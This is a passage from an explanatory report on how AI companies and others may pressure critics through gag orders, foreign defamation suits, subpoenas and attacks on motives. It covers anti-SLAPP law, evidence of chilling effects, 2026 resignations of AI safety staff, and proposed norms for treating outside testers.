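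Meta's best reply to the first argument is that she agreed to these restrictions and was paid for them, whereas the First Amendment limits what the government can impose. She answers that the order restricts her far more than the agreement did. Of her three arguments, only the first would be much use to an AI researcher who had signed a similar agreement, because the other two depend mainly on her harassment allegations.

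A judge heard both sides on 20 August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled his main hearing for October. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described the order as still in force and quoted Wynn-Williams on its effect: "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter."

OpenAI's 2024 exit papers also combined a permanent non-disparagement promise with an arbitration clause. Before OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms, it could have tried to enforce them against a departing safety researcher, as Meta did with Wynn-Williams.

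### Lawsuits in Europe

A company can also sue an American critic abroad. X, which was already suing Media Matters in Texas, also sued it for defamation in Ireland, and a California judge ordered X to stop pursuing the Irish case. Varona (2025) reports in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* that the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long before trying to move the dispute to California. Irish law does not require a public figure to prove actual malice. A 2010 US law generally stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards, but the critic still has to pay for a defence in the foreign court or risk losing by default.

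The EU's anti-SLAPP Directive of 2024 gave member states until 7 May 2026 to protect people who speak or campaign on matters of public interest. It covers every member state except Denmark and applies to civil cases with a cross-border element. National courts must be able to:

- dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, with the claimant having to substantiate it;
- require the claimant to deposit money towards the critic's costs;
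- order a claimant who has abused the courts to pay the critic's legal costs, and impose penalties.

The Directive also protects people in the EU from abusive lawsuits brought outside it. If an American developer brought such a case in California against a campaign group in Berlin, the group could seek compensation in a German court, and German courts would have to refuse to enforce any resulting American judgment.

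The Directive sets minimum standards, so a critic has to check the national law that implements it. A purely domestic case, such as a French developer suing a French nonprofit over a local matter, may fall outside it. The Directive also excludes arbitration, so it would not have stopped a proceeding like Meta's.

### Trade-secret suits against departing engineers

AI companies sometimes sue employees who leave, but usually over competition. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files about its chatbot Grok. Li was not publicly criticising xAI's safety practices, so the case is not evidence that xAI sues its critics.

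A trade-secret claim against a whistleblower could look similar, especially if she had copied files before leaving, but it would differ in what happened to the information. An engineer who takes training methods to a competitor harms the company commercially, whereas an evaluator who gives a regulator three pages of failed safety tests mostly harms the company's reputation and may have immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

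An advocacy group that publishes leaked test results has a different defence. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. That case was about wiretapping, and judges may give more weight to a company's trade secrets than the Court gave to the callers' privacy. The defence would also be far weaker if the group had asked an employee to copy the results.

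### What an early dismissal saves

In a hypothetical case, a developer sues a three-person nonprofit for defamation over a report on the developer's safety tests. The nonprofit's lawyer charges $400 an hour. Under California's anti-SLAPP law, a judge grants the nonprofit's motion to strike the suit and orders the developer to pay 80% of the nonprofit's legal fees. In a state without such a law, the nonprofit wins at trial but recovers none of its fees.

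| Stage | Early dismissal in California | Victory at trial elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First motion | $48,000 | $24,000 |
| Discovery and expert witnesses | None | $380,000 |
| Motion to decide the case without a trial | None | $60,000 |
| Trial | None | $240,000 |
| Application for fees | $8,000 | None |
| Total bill | $56,000 | $704,000 |
| Fees recovered | $44,800 | None |
| Final cost to the nonprofit | $11,200 | $704,000 |

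Winning at trial costs the nonprofit about 63 times as much as winning early. Even a nonprofit that was certain to win might agree to withdraw its report if the developer dropped the case, because it would avoid the cost of a trial.

The motion can fail, though. If it has a 75% chance of success, and failure leads to a full trial at a total cost of $728,000, the nonprofit's average cost is about $190,000. An appeal can also delay repayment. If the developer appealed and defending the ruling cost another $40,000, the nonprofit might have to pay $96,000 before it recovered anything, which is more than The Midas Project's annual income. Because the developer may have to pay the fees, some lawyers will take a strong case without charging the client up front.

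Early dismissal can cost more than the nonprofit's whole bill in California. Wayfarer must pay The New York Times $171,000, which is more than three times as much. Even that sum would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so anti-SLAPP laws protect critics mainly by ending weak cases quickly.

### Why anti-SLAPP laws do not stop subpoenas

California's anti-SLAPP motion asks a judge to strike a legal claim, so a non-party can't use it against a subpoena from a company that has made no claim against them. The motion also pauses discovery, but this helps a non-party only if someone being sued has filed it. The EU Directive has the same limitation because it protects people against court proceedings brought over their public participation. Encode and the other groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 therefore had to rely on the ordinary rules for objecting to subpoenas.

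California treats serving a subpoena as part of the right to petition the courts, so if a nonprofit later sued a developer for abusing the legal process, the developer could file its own anti-SLAPP motion. The nonprofit might then have to pay the developer's legal fees.

Some laws already protect against a few kinds of subpoena. In Washington, D.C., a person can file a special motion to quash a demand for identifying information if the lawsuit arises from advocacy on a public issue, and can recover legal fees if the motion succeeds. California makes the losing side pay the legal fees of someone who defeats certain out-of-state attempts to identify an anonymous internet user. Both laws focus on identity, so neither would clearly cover a nonprofit's strategy papers or its messages with legislators.

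Legislators could close the gap by letting non-parties file a similar motion against any subpoena that seeks their donors, sources or advocacy files. The company would have to show specific reasons to believe the files contained important evidence that it could not get from its opponent in the lawsuit. The non-party could withhold the files until a judge ruled, and if the company lost, it would pay the non-party's legal fees. A group that had spent $32,000 objecting to a subpoena and fighting it in court could recover most of that money without proving the company had acted improperly.

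Companies could fairly object that they would struggle to prove a secret arrangement between a critic and a competitor before seeing any documents. The new motion could exempt requests about whether the company's opponent in the lawsuit had paid the critic. OpenAI could then still have asked Encode whether Musk had funded it, but would have had to justify its request for all documents about SB 53.

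A state law would not have been enough in that case, because OpenAI issued its subpoenas in a federal lawsuit. Congress would have to create the new motion, or the federal courts would have to amend Rule 45 through their rule-making process.

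## Judging whether a company is silencing its critics

A court can decide whether a subpoena or lawsuit is lawful, but not whether it silenced anyone. Even a lawful demand can frighten a small group into dropping a campaign, while a determined critic can respond to an abusive one by speaking out more.

### Why silence is hard to measure

A chilling effect consists of things people did not do. An engineer decides not to email a regulator, or a charity drops a report before anyone outside has heard of it, and neither decision leaves a record. Journalists can therefore interview only the critics who were not scared into silence.

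Counting a company's public critics is not enough to judge whether it is silencing others. Suppose 20 employees would publicly raise worries about their company if they had nothing to fear, but fear keeps half of them quiet. Then a serious accident makes the worries more pressing, so 60 would speak if they felt free to, and fear again keeps half of them quiet. The public now hears 30 critics instead of ten and may conclude that people can speak freely, although the number kept quiet by fear has also risen from ten to 30.

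People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to threats. They may agree with the company, doubt that anyone would act, or not want to hurt the value of their shares.

### Evidence that could show a chilling effect

Anonymous surveys can reach people who never spoke publicly. Security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software, do similar work to outside AI testers. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) reports a survey of about 400 of them by a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency. Sixty per cent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally did coordinate their disclosures, so many of those who worried about legal action coordinated anyway.

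Abandoned projects are better evidence because they show what people did. In September 2023, two months after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed social media researchers for Reuters. The respondents reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most of the respondents feared that X would sue them. However, X had also ended academics' free access to its data that year, which would have stopped many of the projects even without a lawsuit.

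Researchers can also compare behaviour before and after a sudden change. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks publicised US internet surveillance. For AI, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised annual figures on covered employees' reports from 2027. A rise in reports could mean that employees feel safer, that more of them know about the law, or that more of them see something dangerous.

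Lost funding and insurance are harder to trace, because donors and insurers seldom give reasons. Unusually, according to Tyler Johnston, at least one of the insurers that refused to cover The Midas Project cited OpenAI's dispute with Musk as the reason.

No known study of this kind covers critics of AI companies, and GAO's interviews did not focus on them. The evidence for a chilling effect in AI is therefore mostly testimony.

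### What the subpoenaed groups did next

Nonprofit leaders found OpenAI's subpoenas unsettling and saw them as intimidation, according to *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They worried that the questions about Musk would make them look tied to him and damage their credibility. Robert Ross, who used to run a large health foundation, called the subpoenas "distressing". His opinion carries some weight because he had served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work.

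This testimony shows that the subpoenas distressed people and took up their time, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up. In 2026, at least four of the seven groups that reported subpoenas, or their leaders, were still publicly criticising AI developers or helping to sue them. The San Francisco Foundation's Judith Bell criticised the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, and Johnston published a long investigation of people who attack AI safety advocates. Encode kept working on SB 53, which became law less than two months after the subpoena arrived. Nathan Calvin did delay his public account of the subpoenas, but he says he did so to protect the bill.

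The seven groups OpenAI subpoenaed were unusually committed, and Encode had free lawyers. A new charity watching from a distance might have chosen another subject to avoid a subpoena. Outsiders would probably not learn of that decision.

Money can also discourage criticism, because a group that hopes for a grant has a reason not to criticise the funder. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits. PICO California, which received $450,000, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that campaigned over the restructuring. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant put no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition, though a grantee that had decided to keep quiet would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

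Joshua Achiam said in an October 2025 post that he might be risking his whole career by criticising the subpoenas. He was evidently afraid, but OpenAI did not dismiss him over the post. He stayed at the company until July 2026, by which time he was its chief futurist.

### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his thread had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation thread by Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI.

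Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

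David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In early October he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic saying the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI responded by describing its plans for tighter security, more outside testing and better monitoring. A day or two before he resigned, news had broken that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

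Both men criticised powerful employers to huge audiences, and neither is known to have been sued for it. This is good evidence that a departing employee could make general criticisms in 2026. Both companies stopped routinely using non-disparagement clauses in 2024, which may have helped. But both men had already quit, and neither needed to reveal a secret to make his case. An employee who wants to stay, or whose warning depends on a confidential test result, faces a different risk.

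Hubinger's reply is better evidence about Anthropic than Coxon's thread because Hubinger still worked there. But he is senior, and a junior engineer might not feel as safe speaking up.

### The nonprofit suit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) allege that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. Much of their evidence is the chief executives' own warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,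 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology among the plaintiffs' lawyers. OpenAI subpoenaed that group in 2025, and a year later one of its lawyers was helping to sue the company. But a subpoena probably frightens lawyers less than it frightens other critics.

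The suit also changes what the companies may reasonably ask for. A private group can sue under this California law only if it has lost money or property, and the four plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work. The companies can fairly demand budgets and staff records to test that claim, but it doesn't justify demanding every donor's name. OpenAI's request for Encode's financial records was much harder to justify, because Encode was not suing anyone.

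### Accusations about funding and motives

A company or an official can also put pressure on critics by questioning their honesty. Some of these questions are fair, such as who pays a critic and whether the critic owns shares in a competitor, because the answers affect how far to trust claims that nobody can check. An accusation is unfair when the accuser has no evidence for it, or treats a bad motive as proof that the criticism is false.

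In 2025, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary fairly asked whether the critics' backers owned stakes in competitors. Her colleague Jason Kwon went further by hinting, on weak evidence, that The Midas Project had been formed to help Elon Musk, which the group denied.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more detailed version of the argument in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He wrote that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement worried about AI before he joined either company, and that the movement's practised media strategy helped to spread the posts, but he thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

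Coxon had already denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, thought Coxon had stumbled into the attention "totally unaware" of what was coming (Lambert, 2026, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*). Even if Goertzel is right about the publicity, campaigners often plan their announcements, and planning does not make a claim false. According to news reports, Coxon left two months before his equity vested, which makes a financial motive less likely. Sacks disputed the warnings themselves, telling CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), which is ordinary disagreement that can be answered with evidence.

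Outside testers have faced similar attacks. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, targets METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The group calls METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator, which raises a legitimate question about METR's independence. It also complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, but that is irrelevant to whether METR's tests are accurate.

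*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examined the attacks that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked after Coxon's thread. He found that accounts linked to the White House, AI investors and industry-funded political groups did much of the posting, although some prominent accounts had no known ties to the industry.

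Johnston's data show who was loud, but not that anyone coordinated them. Any thread that reached so many people would have drawn a burst of hostile posts. He also has a stake in the argument, because he runs a group that AI companies have an interest in discrediting. He concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too.

The same standard applies to critics. On 18 November 2026 a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors while racing to build dangerous systems. Its signatories include the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The Center for AI Safety announced its signature in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), and its co-founder Dan Hendrycks has been xAI's safety adviser. Anthropic could fairly ask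 these people about their interests in competitors, but it would still have to answer the charge that it weakened its safety pledges.

Some social media users want everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. This would be a reasonable custom, and it would often help the critics, since someone who still holds shares usually loses money if people believe the criticism.

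### Norms for dealing with outside groups and testers

Critics' complaints about the 2025 subpoenas suggest several rules that a company could adopt voluntarily. Only the rule on outside testers comes from a formal campaign.

| Norm | Who has argued for it | Adoption by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask informally first | Johnston, in effect, by saying he would not have minded a question about Musk's money | No developer has publicly promised it |
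| Limit demands to the stated issue | Michael Page, the former OpenAI employee, and the Heritage Foundation | Court rules require some of this, but no developer has promised more |
| Do not demand lobbying files while legislators are debating a bill | Nobody formally, though it would answer Calvin's main complaint | None |
| Have the board review legal action against critics | Nobody formally, though it would address Achiam's warning about small choices that nobody challenges | None |
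| Protect good-faith outside testers | The signatories of the March 2024 open letter on safe harbours | Partial |

One could object that a company in a lawsuit should not give up lawful tools. Its lawyers have a duty to defend it, and a competitor that knew the company had promised not to use those tools could run its campaign through nonprofits. Asking informally first can also backfire, because a group with something to hide could delete its documents before a subpoena required it to keep them.

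This objection applies most strongly to asking informally first. A company that feared deletion could send a narrow subpoena at once and offer to accept a signed statement in reply. A ban on demanding lobbying files while a bill is being debated would burden the company more, because California's legislators debate bills for most of the year and discovery deadlines could pass in the meantime. The company could ask the group to preserve the files and ask the judge for more time.

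An honest litigant loses very little by limiting its demands to the stated issue. OpenAI said it wanted to know about Musk, and it could have found out by asking only about him.

Board review would also take few resources, but its value depends on who sits on the board. The OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, so a review by the foundation would mostly be the company's directors reviewing themselves.

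Protection for testers has advanced the furthest. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no similar commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump that commits participating companies to independent external auditors. California also passed two laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

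These measures help testers whom a company or a state approves. The open letter instead asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test public models in good faith, whether or not the company invited them. The US Justice Department made a comparable promise in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers with hacking, but that policy does not stop companies from suing. Invited testers are vulnerable too, because a company that dislikes their findings may be able to invite someone else next time.

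### Questions for a new case

Five questions help an outsider to judge a company's action against a critic:

1. What does the company say it needed, and does the action fit that need?
2. Would a milder step have worked?
3. How has it treated people who did the same thing without criticising it?
4. Has it disclosed enough for anyone to check its account?
5. What will other potential critics conclude?

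In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. The case is hard to judge. If the researchers had exposed model weights or security details, dismissal would fit the stated reason, and a warning might not have been enough. But dismissal would look excessive if they had discussed safety findings with trusted outsiders.

Achiam made this point publicly after he had left, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but he said that the type of information mattered enormously and that OpenAI had not disclosed enough. The third question has no public answer either.

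The fifth question is easier to answer. Colleagues who believe Mikita Balesni's account of why he lost his job will be more careful about talking to outside safety organisations, even though OpenAI had promised weeks earlier to bring in outside evaluators.

These answers do not show whether the dismissals were an attempt to silence critics. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by saying what kind of information the researchers mishandled, without revealing the information itself.
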